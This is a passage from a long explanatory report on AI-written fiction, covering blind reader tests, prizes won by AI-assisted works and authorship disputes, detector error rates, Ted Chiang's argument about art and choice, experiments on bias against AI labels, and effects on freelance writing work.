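The readers in *Shared Worlds, Private Minds* were more generous, giving the best of three systems an average of 84.5 out of 100 and the other two about 80. The Full Context method scored highest for a coherent world (88) and lowest for style and creativity (72). The ranking of the systems means little, because there were only five stories per system and readers differed by an average of 9 points on style. But the results fit Wan and Chen's evidence that consistency is becoming manageable, though a consistent story can still be dull.

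*If you think AI can write your book* (Bransford, 2026) gives a harsher view from publishing. Agents, literary journals and freelance editors are struggling with the number of machine-written submissions, and some editors have been asked to make such novels sound human. Bransford has found some of AI's ideas interesting but says it is "not good at writing a book", which is close to what the Maryland readers thought. But submissions from people who let AI do nearly everything are not a fair sample of what it can do.

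Elkins gives the same warning about her own argument. She thinks that claims about what a model "cannot do" may partly be claims about how people have used it. Her laboratory's preliminary results on access and prompting come from a study of complete machine-written novels. The Maryland researchers don't claim that their method is the best way to generate a novel, and stronger models have come out since they made most of their books.

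### Romance novels, human editors and exact briefs

Some successful books don't need everything Elkins describes. She says the obstacles in modern romance novels tend to be more superficial, and the changes of heart less profound, than in Austen's. Wilkins (2026) reports in *Author Says the Hundreds of Full-Length Romance Novels She Publishes Every Year* that the South African author Coral Hart has published about 370 AI-written romance novels since February 2025. Hart uses ChatGPT for dialogue and Grok for sex scenes. She says that she can now draft a whole book "in one sequence" and that the books are selling. A web novel written with AI has also won a contest.

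Hart is the only source for her claims about sales and quality, but her pace shows how someone can avoid the time it takes to choose among drafts. She publishes a book about every 42 hours, and reading twelve drafts of a 50,000-word novel would take 40 hours. She must therefore accept nearly every book the models produce, perhaps with some editing. That may be good enough for readers who want another story of a familiar kind, but it doesn't help her find an exceptional one.

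A person can also guide the model as it writes. Chakrabarty and colleagues argue that people already write novels piece by piece, so a writer could build one from short machine-written passages, and that companies such as Sudowrite already help customers do this. Fabula lets writers change a character's history, a single scene or a line of dialogue, then regenerate what follows. Elkins says that keeping a person involved throughout is the most successful approach her group has found. It works partly because the person supplies the planning and judgement that the model lacks, so a good novel made this way is evidence that the model can usefully assist a writer, not that it can write a novel by itself.

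Comparing novels with pictures can also be unfair to writing, because a single picture is more like a poem than a novel. Making a picture to an exact brief is hard too, as Jason Allen's 80 hours of prompting showed.

A picture book would be a fairer comparison for a novel than a single picture, because its heroine also has to stay consistent. But an editor could check thirty illustrations in a few minutes, while finding the chapter where a character forgets what she knows could take six hours.

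## Literary prizes and AI-written entries, 2024 to 2026

Works containing machine-written text won several literary prizes between 2024 and 2026, but the machine's share was often small or unclear. The main exception is a Japanese web novel whose author said AI had produced most of it. Organisers of two other prizes investigated accusations of AI use and cleared the winners. The case of one French prize novel is still unresolved.

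A prize win is weak evidence of what AI can write until someone establishes how much of the entry the machine wrote. Prize organisers usually have only the author's word for this, whereas researchers who run a blind test know who wrote each text. A prize can still look like stronger evidence than a blind test because the judges read complete works and choose from many entries.

### Winners who acknowledged using AI

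The table shows how much AI contributed to six prizewinners. Details of the Japanese cases come from *Award-Winning AI Literature*, a list on James Yu's website, and details of the French novel come from Blick's *Polémique au Goncourt* (2026).

| Winner | Prize | What AI contributed |
|---|---|---|
| *Sympathy Tower Tokyo*, a novel by Rie Kudan | Akutagawa Prize, 2024 | About one page of 143 |
| *Modest Skill "Tidying Up" Is the Strongest!*, a web novel | AlphaPolis grand prize and readers' award, 2025 | A large majority of the text |
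| *Genome Tower*, a story by Shamizui | Nikkei Hoshi grand prize, 2026 | Apparently just the name of a fictional disease |
| *Parallel Self-Mediation Co., Ltd.*, a story by En Shijima | Nikkei Hoshi excellence award, 2026 | Unclear, but the author described the work as more like "choosing" than "writing" |
| *Erinnerung*, a story by Rino Takinouchi | Nikkei Hoshi excellence award, 2026 | Initial material, which the author rewrote extensively |
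| *L'Inconnue du quai de Javel*, a novel by Philippe Jaenada | Prix Goncourt, 2026 | Ten words, plus some research |

Kudan's win is weak evidence that machines can write literary prose. She consulted ChatGPT's output when writing the replies of an AI in her novel, so the judges rewarded a novelist who had made a fictional chatbot sound realistic. She first guessed that ChatGPT was involved in about 5 percent of the book, or seven pages, and later said about one page, which suggests that authors' own estimates can be rough.

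*Französischer Literaturpreis* (Knauth, 2026) reported that Jaenada told a radio interviewer about his use of ChatGPT the day after he won the Goncourt, France's top literary prize. He had asked two chatbots which dries faster on a mild Paris night, a woman's long hair or the paving stones, and found their precise, contradictory answers stupid. He had also looked up whether a corpse's fingers wrinkle in hot water. He had hidden half a machine-written sentence in the book as a game. It plays on the French idiom "it eats no bread", which means that something costs nothing, by adding that believing doesn't put any bread on the table either. Dozens of readers sent him guesses and none was right, but they were looking for only ten words in a long novel.

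The Nikkei Hoshi award, a short-story prize that accepts AI-assisted work, is more informative because its organisers counted how many entrants used AI. In 2026 they classed 491 of 2,107 entries, or 23 percent, as partly AI-made. Three of the four winners in the general division had used AI somewhere. If AI-assisted entries had the same chance of winning as any others, at least three of four winners would be AI-assisted only about 4 percent of the time:

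4 × 0.233³ × 0.767 + 0.233⁴ ≈ 0.042

The AI-assisted entries may have done better than the rest, but AI may not be the reason. The people who used it may have been stronger or more determined writers, and the 2,107 entries may include other divisions with different habits. The "AI-assisted" label also covers very different kinds of help. Shamizui apparently took only a name from AI, while Takinouchi started from ChatGPT's text, fixed its confused pronouns and broken logic, and wrote a new ending. Toh Katagiri, whose 2025 winner the organisers also classed as AI-assisted, reportedly told other finalists that every sentence was Katagiri's own.

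The AlphaPolis case is the best evidence for machine writing. A mostly machine-written fantasy won both the grand prize and the readers' award. This fits the blind tests where general readers preferred machine-written stories, and suggests that their preference can extend beyond flash fiction. However, people usually read web novels in instalments, so some may have voted before reaching the later chapters, where machine-written fiction tends to get worse. It is also unclear how much the author contributed. AlphaPolis later cancelled the print edition and a manga adaptation and changed its rules, though it may not have formally revoked the awards.

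### Two winners accused and cleared

Jamir Nazir won the Caribbean round of the 2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize with "The Serpent in the Grove", a story about a Trinidadian man who has tried and failed to kill his wife. The literary magazine Granta published it in May, and accusations that AI had written it soon followed. Dancey-Downs quotes one of its puzzling lines: "She had the kind of walking that made benches become men".

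Kejera (2026) reports in *Write Me a Commonwealth Story* that the detector Pangram was then run on every winning story since 2012, and that it classed Nazir's story and stories by two other writers as made with at least "some" AI. Nazir had also publicly praised language models, which Kejera thinks made the accusation plausible. But plenty of people who praise these models write their own fiction, and a human writer's experiment can produce a strange image as easily as a machine can.

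The Commonwealth Foundation, which runs the prize, investigated and said it was satisfied that Nazir had not used AI. It then named him the overall winner, as Scroll.in's *Jamir Nazir wins 2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize* (2026) reported on 30 June. Granta decided to stop entering publishing partnerships that give it no editorial control.

In October, the writer Vauhini Vara alleged in The Atlantic that the 2026 winner of the Caine Prize for African Writing, "The Blue Fighter" by Simbarashe Steyn Kundizeza, might also be AI-generated. Pangram had flagged almost the entire story. Kundizeza denied using AI and said the story drew on his family's experiences.

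The Caine Prize's *Press* page describes the month-long review that followed. Reviewers interviewed Kundizeza, the judges and the journal that first published the story. An independent digital forensics investigator examined the metadata of four Word drafts, which records when and how someone edited them. The drafts represented up to 27 hours of writing and editing. The reviewers also traced the story from an idea in April 2025 to a finished text in June, after long exchanges with the poet who had inspired it. They found no evidence that AI had produced the story, and the prize confirmed the award on 11 November.

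The prize had an interest in clearing its winner, so it matters that an outsider analysed the files. The drafts are evidence of how this story developed, whereas Pangram's result shows only that the finished text resembles machine writing. A determined cheat could fake drafts, and no review can completely rule out AI use, but neither Nazir's win nor Kundizeza's should count as a success for AI.

Some critics cited stereotypes about African life as further evidence against Kundizeza, and said Nazir had won because literary institutions favour "formulaic" postcolonial fiction. Kejera, whose story made the Commonwealth shortlist in 2020, reread every winner since 2012 to check whether they were formulaic. The stories shared features such as reflective characters and little plot, but Kejera found them too experimental to be formulaic. Stereotypes are also poor evidence of AI, because people relied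 on them long before language models existed.

### The unresolved Fnac case

Thélyson Orélien, a Haitian-Canadian writer, won the Prix du Roman Fnac on 21 September 2026 for *C'était ça ou mourir* (*It Was That or Die*). The same day, an anonymous account called "Balance ton Claude" (roughly "Expose your Claude") raised the alarm about AI. The novel was also on the Goncourt's longlist of 16, but the Goncourt academy removed it four days later. The Goncourt is worth only about €10, but it can add hundreds of thousands of copies to the winner's sales (Murua, 2026, *Thélyson Orélien Withdrawn from Prix Goncourt 2026 First Selection Over AI Controversy*).

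*French literary prize removes novel from longlist after AI claims* (The Citizen, 2026) reported that Orélien denied the accusation and said he was putting together a file with his publishers to prove that he had written the book. In mid-October he told the news agency AFP that no sentence in the book came from a machine, though he acknowledged using AI for research. He also admitted plagiarism in some of his old newspaper columns. *Affaire Thélyson Orélien* (Chauvin, 2026) adds that he couldn't produce drafts from before autumn 2025, although he had submitted the novel on 12 September that year.

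His Quebec publisher, Boréal, initially trusted his denials and planned to keep the book on sale, although he had produced no proof. It then gathered the novel's drafts and commissioned an outside analysis, which found traces of AI tags in the metadata of some documents. On 21 October Boréal announced that it would not reprint the novel or publish any more of his books, because he had repeatedly assured it that he had not used AI.

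Boréal also said it still did not know how much AI had contributed to the novel, according to Ndongo in *Les Éditions du Boréal rompent leurs liens avec Thélyson Orélien*. A tag in a file suggests that an AI tool handled the document or some of its text, but it does not show whether the tool drafted a chapter, corrected the spelling or supplied a note. The finding undermines Orélien's assurances to Boréal but does little to settle who wrote the book. In early November, Blick still described the case as suspected large-scale AI use.

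People on social media saw a contradiction when the academy excluded Orélien and then gave the Goncourt to Jaenada, who admitted using AI. The cases differ in openness and possibly in scale, since Jaenada identified the exact sentence involved, while Orélien denied that there were any. But the academy removed Orélien's novel almost a month before its publisher, Boréal, announced its findings, so the academy acted on much weaker evidence than Boréal later had.

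### Why a detector can't settle authorship

Detectors look for statistical differences between human and machine text, and they sometimes flag human work by mistake. The chance that a flagged story really is machine-written depends on how many machine-written stories there were to begin with:

chance = (machine share × catch rate) / (machine share × catch rate + human share × false-alarm rate)

The table uses invented rates to show how much this matters. It assumes that the detector catches 95 percent of machine-written stories.

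| Share of entries written by machine | If it flags 1% of human stories | If it flags 0.1% of human stories |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 49% | 91% |
| 10% | 91% | 99% |
| 25% | 97% | 99.7% |

In the worst case shown, half of all accusations would be false, even though the detector correctly identifies 99 percent of human-written stories. A flag therefore justifies asking for an author's drafts, but not canceling an award.

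It is uncertain how often Pangram mistakes human-written prize fiction for AI writing. It flagged none of the human passages in the imitation contest run by Chakrabarty and colleagues, but if it checked all 150, that result is still consistent with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 2 percent. The writers of those passages, nearly all trained in creative writing, also do not represent the people who enter international prizes well.

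An average rate can also hide large differences between writers. Kejera cites Stanford research on detectors' bias against non-native English writers. In 2023, the researchers ran seven detectors on essays that non-native speakers had written for an English test, and on average the detectors wrongly flagged more than half. Detectors have improved since then, and Pangram was not among the seven, so that figure shouldn't be applied to it. The risk is still serious for prizes that attract writers from across Africa, the Caribbean and Asia. If a detector wrongly flagged 5 percent of one group's stories, and machines had written 1 percent of that group's entries, only 16 percent of its flagged stories would be machine-written.

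Detectors also miss machine text, particularly from models fine-tuned on one author. An entrant who knows this can avoid detection, while an honest writer with an unusual style has no reason to try. A detector's score also can't show how a writer used AI. A story that a writer finished and then polished with a chatbot may resemble one the chatbot wrote.

Organisers and journalists still use detectors because reading drafts and interviewing authors takes weeks. In 2024 a poetry competition for migrant writers in Singapore withdrew all eight winners after deciding that AI had generated three of the entries. Its review relied partly on the detectors Scribbr and QuillBot. RTL's *De l'IA cachée dans les romans du Goncourt ?* (2026) reported that, after the Orélien scandal, all eight novels on the Goncourt's second list also went through Pangram's software.

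### New rules and a prize for AI fiction

The Caine Prize now asks authors to disclose AI use in advance. For the 2027 prize, every story a publisher submits must come with an AI declaration, and every shortlisted writer must also provide one. Judges will receive guidance on raising concerns, and the prize will publish its procedure for investigating them. In its statement on the Kundizeza review, the prize also says that detectors alone are not a reliable basis for determining authorship.

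A declaration won't stop someone who is willing to lie, but it gives organisers a clear reason to withdraw an award if the lie comes out. It works best when entrants have to say what the AI did. Shamizui and the AlphaPolis winner would both have to answer yes if asked only whether they had used AI, although one apparently took a single name from it and the other most of a novel.

Writers' organisations have struggled to agree on a position. Dancey-Downs reports that Britain's Society of Authors launched a "Human Authored" logo in March 2026 so that writers could declare their books free of machine writing. In October it helped launch a charter that allowed publishers and prizes to use AI if they did so transparently and ethically. The society withdrew barely a week later, after its members objected.

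The Prix Pascal, a new French prize, takes the opposite approach and rewards fiction made with AI. Archimag's *C'était ça ou écrire avec l'IA* (2026) says the prize aims to find a work that a person and a machine made together. Entrants must submit their prompts and explain their process, and the winner gets help with publication. Dancey-Downs considers the prize a provocation at a time when writers are organising against machine-made novels, and Euronews' *Prix Pascal* (2026) called its timing problematic. Still, entrants have no reason to hide their use of AI, so the prize could produce better evidence than most others.

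### What judges' choices establish

The acknowledged cases of AI use show that a work written with AI can win a prize, and that a mostly machine-written web novel can please both readers and the judges of a popular contest. But a person chose what to submit and often rewrote it, so these cases don't show that a model working alone can match good professional writers.

Someone can greatly improve their chance of winning a contest with a machine-written story just by generating many and choosing the best. Suppose only one machine-written story in 500 is good enough to win a particular contest. Someone who submits the first story the model produces has a 0.2 percent chance of submitting a winner. If they generate 100 and can recognise the best, the chance rises to 18 percent (1 − 0.998¹⁰⁰). Novels take far longer to compare than stories, which may be one reason so many AI-assisted winners are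 short.

Two earlier prizes show how much people can contribute to work made with AI. In 2021 a collection of poems by the early model GPT-2 won Slovakia's annual prize for the best original book of Slovak poetry. Zuzana Husárová and Ľubomír Panák had trained the model on 2,108 Slovak works, selected poems from its output and edited them lightly. The following year Kamome Ashizawa won a Hoshi award with one of 101 stories made with AI in three weeks. Ashizawa had written most of the winning story but left most of the writing in the other hundred to the AI.

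A Chinese science fiction contest in 2023 came closer to a blind test. Its organiser invited Shen Yang to enter a story that AI had written over 66 rounds of prompting, and didn't tell the judges that AI had written it. The story won a second prize, but so did 17 others, and 90 of roughly 200 entries received an award of some kind.

The way prizes filter entries may also favour machine writing. Kejera explains that the first readers, often volunteers, get through hundreds of stories quickly and tend to prefer those whose point is clear within a paragraph or two. The final judges never see the stories these readers reject. Language models are good at making a point clear quickly, so their stories may get past this stage more easily than slow or difficult human ones.

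Known cases also don't reliably show how often AI-assisted work wins, because they leave out authors who didn't disclose using AI and the many AI-assisted entries that lost. The Hoshi award is unusual in reporting how many entrants used AI as well as how many winners did. If the Prix Pascal published its entrants' prompts and discarded drafts, readers could compare a winning text with everything the AI wrote for it.

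## Ted Chiang's argument that art needs human choices, and how audiences react when told

En Shijima described making a prizewinning story with AI as more like "choosing" than "writing". The American science fiction writer Ted Chiang thinks writing itself consists of thousands of choices. In his New Yorker essay *Why A.I. Isn't Going to Make Art* (2024), he argues that someone who types a short prompt makes too few choices to create art, and that the program can't make up for the missing ones.

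Audiences may prefer human work whether or not Chiang is right. In experiments, people usually rate a work slightly lower when they think a machine made it, but there is much less evidence that they will pay less for it.

### The argument

Chiang's case has four premises:

- Art results from a very large number of choices, small as well as large. A writer chooses almost every word, so a 10,000-word story takes roughly 10,000 choices.
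- People who prompt a model make few choices. A 100-word prompt contains about 100.
- The model has to fill in the rest. It can average what other writers have done, which produces bland work, or imitate one of them, which produces derivative work.
- Art is communication between an artist and an audience, and a language model doesn't intend to communicate anything.

Chiang concludes that the program's output isn't interesting art and that the person who typed the prompt can't claim credit for it. His points about choices concern how good the work can be and who made it. His point about communication would apply even to a flawless machine-written novel.

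Chiang emphasizes small choices. He doubts that anyone could replace every sentence of a thriller with one that means the same thing and still have an equally entertaining book. Strangers sometimes offer novelists an idea in return for half the proceeds, and he thinks they wrongly see writing the sentences as a chore that comes after the real work.

Chiang allows for exceptions. The film director Bennett Miller used DALL-E 2 to make pictures that the Gagosian gallery exhibited. Miller wrote detailed prompts, had the program revise the results repeatedly, and generated more than 100,000 images to arrive at 20. Chiang calls the pictures striking and says that someone who used tens of thousands of words to control an image could deserve to be called an artist. But Miller couldn't get comparable results from later versions of DALL-E. Chiang compares him to someone who had hacked Microsoft Paint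 to work like Photoshop and then lost the hack in an update. He suspects that OpenAI wants a product that makes pictures with little effort, not one that takes months.

Chiang finds a comparable tool for novels harder to imagine. A user might have to write 100,000 words of prompts to get a different 100,000 words, and few people would buy a program that took as much effort as writing the book. Prompts for a novel are also in the same medium as the result, unlike prompts for a picture, so a sufficiently exact instruction for a sentence is nearly the sentence itself.

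Writing software such as Fabula, which regenerates a story around a writer's changes, has since come somewhat closer to what Chiang had in mind. Using it to control every sentence would be close to writing the novel by hand, but a writer could control much less than that and still make far more choices than go into a 100-word prompt.

### Four replies

#### Cameras also fill in the details

A landscape photographer doesn't choose the position of each leaf. If photographs can be art, then a work can be art without a person choosing most of its details, which seems to contradict Chiang's first premise.

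Chiang answers that photography seemed mechanical at first, but people gradually discovered how much a photographer could control, and now anyone can tell a professional's pictures from an amateur's. He doesn't think a text prompt offers the same range of control.

A better answer for Chiang is that a camera takes its details from the scene in front of it, whereas an image model takes them from patterns in other people's pictures. A photograph can therefore show something no picture has shown before, even if the photographer made only a few decisions. But if he argued this, he would have to give up the idea that the number of choices is what matters.

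#### Selecting and editing are choices

According to this reply, people who use a model can make many choices. Miller generated about 5,000 images for each one he exhibited, and rejecting an image is a choice.

One way to test it is to count how many yes-or-no decisions a selection is worth. Each answer can halve the remaining options, so:

decisions = log₂(number of options)

Picking one picture from 5,000 is equivalent to making about 12 two-way choices. Writing a 10,000-word story takes at least 10,000 such choices, even if the writer considers only two options for each word. By this measure, Chiang is right that someone who generates a large batch and keeps the best contributes very little of the detail.

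But Miller didn't work from one large batch. He kept revising, so what he rejected could affect what he asked for next, and a single finished picture might involve thousands of decisions. The reply therefore works for people who guide a model over many rounds, and fails for people who only pick a winner. (The count also treats all choices as equal, although cutting a bad ending can improve a story more than changing a hundred adjectives.)

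Editing raises a similar problem. Gordon Lish cut Raymond Carver's stories so heavily that he helped create the bare style readers admire, though he was cutting sentences Carver had written. *Is Flourishing Forestalled?*, an essay that broadly supports Chiang, discusses the case and argues that readers want words "to feel chosen". It suggests that ghostwriting seems less objectionable than using a language model because somebody chose the words, even if the person named on the cover did not.

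#### A model doesn't have to produce the average

*LLMs and Literature*, a 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that a language model can do more than average existing writing. It accepts that a generic prompt gets a generic answer, but says that an unusual prompt pushes the model towards combinations that few people have written. The example is a story about a vacuum cleaner that becomes conscious, in a mixture of the styles of Thomas Pynchon, Harlan Ellison and H.P. Lovecraft. In the story the model wrote, the vacuum cleaner's first thought wakes "like a pale worm disturbed in its cosmic soil".

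The best answer on Chiang's side is probably from a commenter on the essay, who argued that an ingenious prompt makes a model's writing interesting for a passage a few times as long as the prompt, and then the originality runs out. On this view, readers get little more originality than the user put in.

The same commenter then gave a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, a short request for a 10,000-word fantasy romance. The love interest had ink-stained fingers, as he usually does in the commenter's experiments, and several metaphors made no sense. But the commenter read to the end, thought the story was better than most amateur fan fiction, and conceded that the criticisms were becoming outdated. This is one reader's opinion, but it suggests the limit depends on the model.

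Imitation, Chiang's other option, has also turned out better than he expected. In the contest between fine-tuned models and trained writers, experts slightly preferred the models' passages. Both the models' and the writers' passages were derivative.

#### Readers can find value that nobody put there

*LLMs and Literature* also denies that literary value depends on communication. It argues that good writing makes people think or feel something, and that a sunset over a lake can do that without anyone intending it. The scholar Leif Weatherby challenges the same premise. According to *Large Language Models As The Tales That Are Sung*, he criticises a "remainder humanism" that ignores the large systems, above all language, that produce culture.

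Chiang's strongest answer is that a sincere apology is valuable because of who is making it, even though "I'm sorry" is about as unoriginal as a sentence can be. He gives a similar example from the 2024 Olympics, when a Google advertisement showed a father using Gemini to write his daughter's fan letter to an athlete. Google withdrew it after a backlash. People expected the letter to come from the girl, even if it wasn't eloquent.

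A poem about grief can disappoint people in this way because it usually seems to come from someone, and a sunset doesn't. The answer is persuasive for letters, memoirs and much poetry, but weaker for a thriller read on a train or the picture on a cereal box.

Chiang argues that a user's intentions don't make up for the model's lack of them. In his comparison, a student who hands in a five-page quotation hasn't written an essay, even if she sincerely believes it expresses exactly what she wanted to say.

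### Originals, copies and the price of authorship

If buyers value a work partly because a person made it, a machine's work of equal quality is only a partial substitute. This economic version of the argument does not depend on a theory of art.

A perfect copy of a painting looks the same as the original but sells for far less. George Newman and Paul Bloom studied why in *Art and authenticity* (2012), using five experiments in which people considered imaginary cases of duplicated objects. The British Psychological Society summarises two reasons: people value the original act of creation, and they feel that an object is special because it came from the artist's own hand.

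The legal scholar Amy Adler (2023) calls this the "norm of authenticity" and argues that the art market depends on it rather than on copyright. She considers the norm arbitrary, "a mutually agreed upon fiction", but buyers still spend money because of it.

They can only do so if they know what they are buying. Banksy once had a vendor sell his original canvases on a New York street without saying who made them. The first sale took four hours, and the buyer bargained two canvases down to $30 each. They were worth at least $150,000 apiece, according to Chicago Booth's *Why We'll Invest in a Banksy*.

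Authenticity protects novels less than it protects paintings. Every copy of a paperback is as good as any other, and none came from the author's hand, so the only part of authenticity's value that applies to a novel is the value of the creative act. Paintings also benefit from scarcity. *Lessons from Alex Imas* reports that making a human-made artwork exclusive raised bids for it by 44 percent in an experiment by the economists Alex Imas and Graelin Mandel. The increase was much smaller when AI had been involved, because people assumed that anyone could reproduce the work, according to JBizNews.

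Even a strong preference for human work has a limit. If two works are equally good, a buyer will choose the human one only if:

value of human authorship > human price − machine price

If a person's novel costs $12 and a machine's costs $3, human authorship has to be worth more than $9 to the reader.

### What a label does to ratings

*The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty*, by Raj, Berg and Seamans, is the largest project to test the same texts under different labels. It covers 16 experiments with 27,491 people, run between March 2023 and June 2024. Telling readers that AI had written a text lowered their ratings by an average of 6.2 percent, according to Michigan Ross' *Readers Less Favorable Toward AI-Generated Creative Writing, Berg Research Finds*. That would lower a story rated 5 on a seven-point scale to about 4.7.

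Readers rate creative writing slightly lower when told that AI generated it, and this penalty is hard to remove. Dolan (2026) reports in *People consistently devalue creative writing generated by artificial intelligence* that researchers tried switching between poetry and prose, replacing human characters with aliens and robots, giving the AI a name and a gender, and having people read about its emotional abilities first, but nothing worked reliably. Readers were just as harsh when told that a person had used AI as a tool. The best explanation for the lower ratings was that the work seemed less authentic.

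The same team had initially reported, in a March 2023 draft titled *Art-ificial Intelligence*, that disclosure had no meaningful effect.

A more recent study, *Know Your Author* (Todasco and Cesare, 2026), also found no reliable penalty for the AI label. Claude wrote two stories of about 200 words, and each of 254 people read one of them, labelled as human-written, labelled as Claude's, or unlabelled. The average ratings were 4.72 with the human label, 4.52 with the AI label and 4.37 with no label, and the differences were not statistically significant.

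This result is consistent with the larger project. The AI label lowered the average by about 4 percent, but the margin of error was roughly 0.44 points either way, so the study was too small to distinguish a 6 percent penalty from no penalty.

It did find a large effect on how much work people thought had gone into the story. They typically guessed 148 minutes when they thought a person had written it, and 6 minutes when they thought Claude had. People who imagined more effort also enjoyed the story more. People who disliked AI were less willing to recommend the story when it had the AI label, but those who liked AI showed no such difference.

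#### Labels can reverse a choice

A label matters more when people choose between two works of similar quality. For *The human-authorship halo*, Haverals and Martin (2025) took 30 passages from an English translation of *Exercises in Style*, in which the French writer Raymond Queneau retells one trivial incident on a bus in 99 styles. They had GPT-4 write its own versions, then asked 556 people and 13 AI models to choose which version better matched the style.

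| Labels | People who chose GPT-4's version | AI models' choices for GPT-4's version |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.3% | 49.4% |
| Correct | 47.8% | 29.8% |
| Swapped | 61.5% | 64.1% |

Swapping the labels moved people's choices by almost 14 percentage points, enough to turn a narrow loss for GPT-4 into a clear win. The AI models were far more biased than people against work labeled as AI, which is another reason to distrust them as judges unless the labels are hidden.

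Part of the human effect may come from Queneau's fame, because the label named him. Haverals and Martin repeated the test with neutral labels and got similar results, but only with the AI models.

#### Pictures

Labelling pictures as AI-made lowers their ratings too. In *Bias Against Artificial Intelligence in Visual Art* (2025), Alwin de Rooij combined the results of earlier experiments. The labels had a small effect on liking and other emotional responses, and a moderate effect on how much meaning and skill people saw in the work. Dolan (2026) explains in *Bias against AI art is so deep* that the bias was weaker among younger people, and weaker in laboratories and galleries than online.

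*Where does the bias begin?* (Wang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested when the bias against art labelled as AI appears. All the paintings were made with Google's Gemini 3 Pro Image, and the researchers kept only those that people couldn't reliably recognise as AI. In the first experiment, 65 people saw pairs of paintings, one labelled as AI and the other as human work. They liked a painting 0.42 points less on a seven-point scale when it was labelled as AI.

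In the second experiment, some people saw each painting for half a second while remembering a four-digit number. Others looked for at least five seconds and thought about what it meant. The penalty was 0.11 points for the quick viewers and 0.45 for the careful ones. When people search for a painting's meaning, it seems to matter whether they think someone put one there, which fits Chiang's view that people look to art for communication.

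In the third experiment, however, adding about 30 words on what a painting showed and might suggest significantly reduced the penalty. GPT-4 drafted the descriptions, which mentioned no artist or intention. Apparently, help finding a meaning in the painting mattered more to viewers than knowing that a person had intended one.

### Whether people pay less

In the survey *Struggle Premium* (2026), 72.9 percent of people said they would pay more for human work, but they may not do so when they have to spend the money.

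Abel and Johnson (2025), in *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, had GPT-4 write a story in the style of the American author Jason Brown and showed the first part to 654 people. Half believed Brown had written it, and the other half knew ChatGPT had. The researchers then asked how much of a 50-cent bonus each reader would give up to see the ending.

The rules encouraged honest answers. A computer would draw a random price, and readers who had offered at least that much would pay the drawn price and get the ending. Readers who offered less than the ending was worth to them risked missing it, and those who offered more risked overpaying. Readers also said how many minutes of typing they would do to get the ending.

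The AI label lowered ratings of the story by 0.28 standard deviations, about enough to move a story from the 50th percentile to the 39th. But it changed the average amount of money readers offered for the story by only 0.2 cents, or about 1 percent, and the amount of work they offered by less than 2 percent. More than a third of the readers said they would pay more for human writing. Those readers rated the AI-labelled story especially low, yet offered about as much for it as for the one they thought Brown had written.

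This is the best evidence that the penalty affects liking more than spending, but it covers a narrow case. The readers were already halfway through, so they were paying to find out what happened, not deciding whether to start. Only a few cents were at stake, and they decided in private, whereas someone buying a book or a print may want to be seen supporting an artist.

Estimates for pictures point the other way. Columbia Business School describes experiments by Blaine Horton, Michael White and Sheena Iyengar in which people valued art labelled as AI-made 62 percent below art labelled as human-made. Participants judged what the art was worth but didn't buy it, so the figure can't be compared directly with Abel and Johnson's offers. The human label raised a picture's perceived value only when people could compare it with AI-labelled pictures. They valued work described as a collaboration between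 the two, whereas Raj and colleagues' readers penalised collaborations as much as AI work.

Labels may have even less influence outside experiments, where people are thinking about other things. In *AI Images, Labels and News Demand*, Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025) showed 2,870 British adults a news article with either a photograph or an AI image, sometimes labelled. Demand for the outlet's newsletter hardly changed, and many people couldn't remember where the picture had come from. News illustrations differ from gallery art, but people look at much paid illustration just as briefly.

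### Where a taste for human authorship protects work

A preference for human authors protects work when buyers know who made it and care enough to pay more. Established novelists are in the best position, because many readers look for them by name. Gallery artists also benefit from selling single objects with a documented history.

Machines can have that advantage too. A portrait of Alan Turing by Ai-Da, a robot, sold at auction for $1.08 million in November 2024. One sale is weak evidence, but it suggests that collectors will sometimes pay for an unusual, non-human origin.

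The preference for human authorship doesn't protect human writers and artists when nobody discloses how a work was made. People tend to assume that a person made whatever they like, as Chen and colleagues found with both the pictures in Alexander's test and Porter and Machery's poems. For each extra point readers gave a poem on a seven-point scale, they were 11.5 percentage points more likely to think that a human had written it. A good machine-made work without a label can therefore benefit from the preference. Sellers have a reason to hide their use of AI, since GPT-4's versions of Queneau did best when people thought Queneau had written them.

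Concealing AI use also hurts writers who don't use AI. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026), a study of Amazon reviews, cites research showing that people distrust AI-written text most when they think some of what they are reading is machine-made and can't tell which. Amazon customers can suspect any book, so an unknown novelist who didn't use AI may still lose readers, and has no reputation to reassure them.

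Horton advises artists to make the human work visible, for example by painting in a museum lobby and then selling the result. He also expects "Verified Human Content" labels. These could help a novelist or a portrait painter if buyers trust the verifier.

They would do much less for people who draw packaging or write product descriptions. These workers usually sell to a company, and the shoppers who see the work never learn who made it. Unless the company expects a backlash for using AI, it has little reason to pay extra for a human author.

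## Paid work for writers and illustrators since 2022

Clients on online freelance platforms have commissioned much less writing since ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and probably fewer pictures, though the evidence for pictures is weaker. There is very little evidence about sales of novels or gallery art. Blind tests can't show whether AI has replaced human work, because a client may switch to AI that is cheaper but writes worse, or keep paying a writer whose work would lose to AI's in a blind test.

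### Before and after ChatGPT

Economists looked for early effects of AI on platforms such as Upwork, where clients hire freelancers for short remote jobs. Brookings' *Is generative AI a job killer?* explains that standard employment contracts are rigid and cover a mix of tasks, so early use of AI might not show up in employment figures. A freelance client who needs one product description can switch to ChatGPT immediately.

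Writing jobs could decline even if AI had no effect, because clients may be posting fewer jobs of every kind. Researchers compare the change in jobs that AI can do with the change in less exposed jobs over the same months. This method, called difference-in-differences, assumes that the two groups would have followed the same trend without AI.

Demirci, Hannane and Zhu (2024), in *Who Is AI Replacing?*, applied it to 1.2 million job posts from July 2021 to July 2023 on a large platform they don't name. They compared writing with data entry, audio and video jobs. Their summary figures imply that writing posts in a typical country and week fell by about 39 percent after ChatGPT's release, while the comparison jobs fell by about 12 percent:

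relative change = (1 − 0.39) / (1 − 0.12) − 1 ≈ −0.31

Writing posts therefore fell about 30 percent further than they would have if they had followed the comparison jobs.

Hui, Reshef and Zhou (2024), in *The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment*, studied freelancers instead of job posts, using the work histories of about 80,000 people on Upwork from January 2022 to April 2023. They compared writers, editors and proofreaders with freelancers in occupations less exposed to AI, then did the same for people who offered design, image editing and art. For the second group, they compared work before and after April 2022, when OpenAI released DALL-E 2.

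| Change relative to less exposed work | Writing | Images |
|---|---|---|
| Job posts (Demirci and colleagues) | −30% | −18% for graphic design, −16% for 3D modelling |
| Jobs started per freelancer (Hui and colleagues) | −2.0% | −2.1% |
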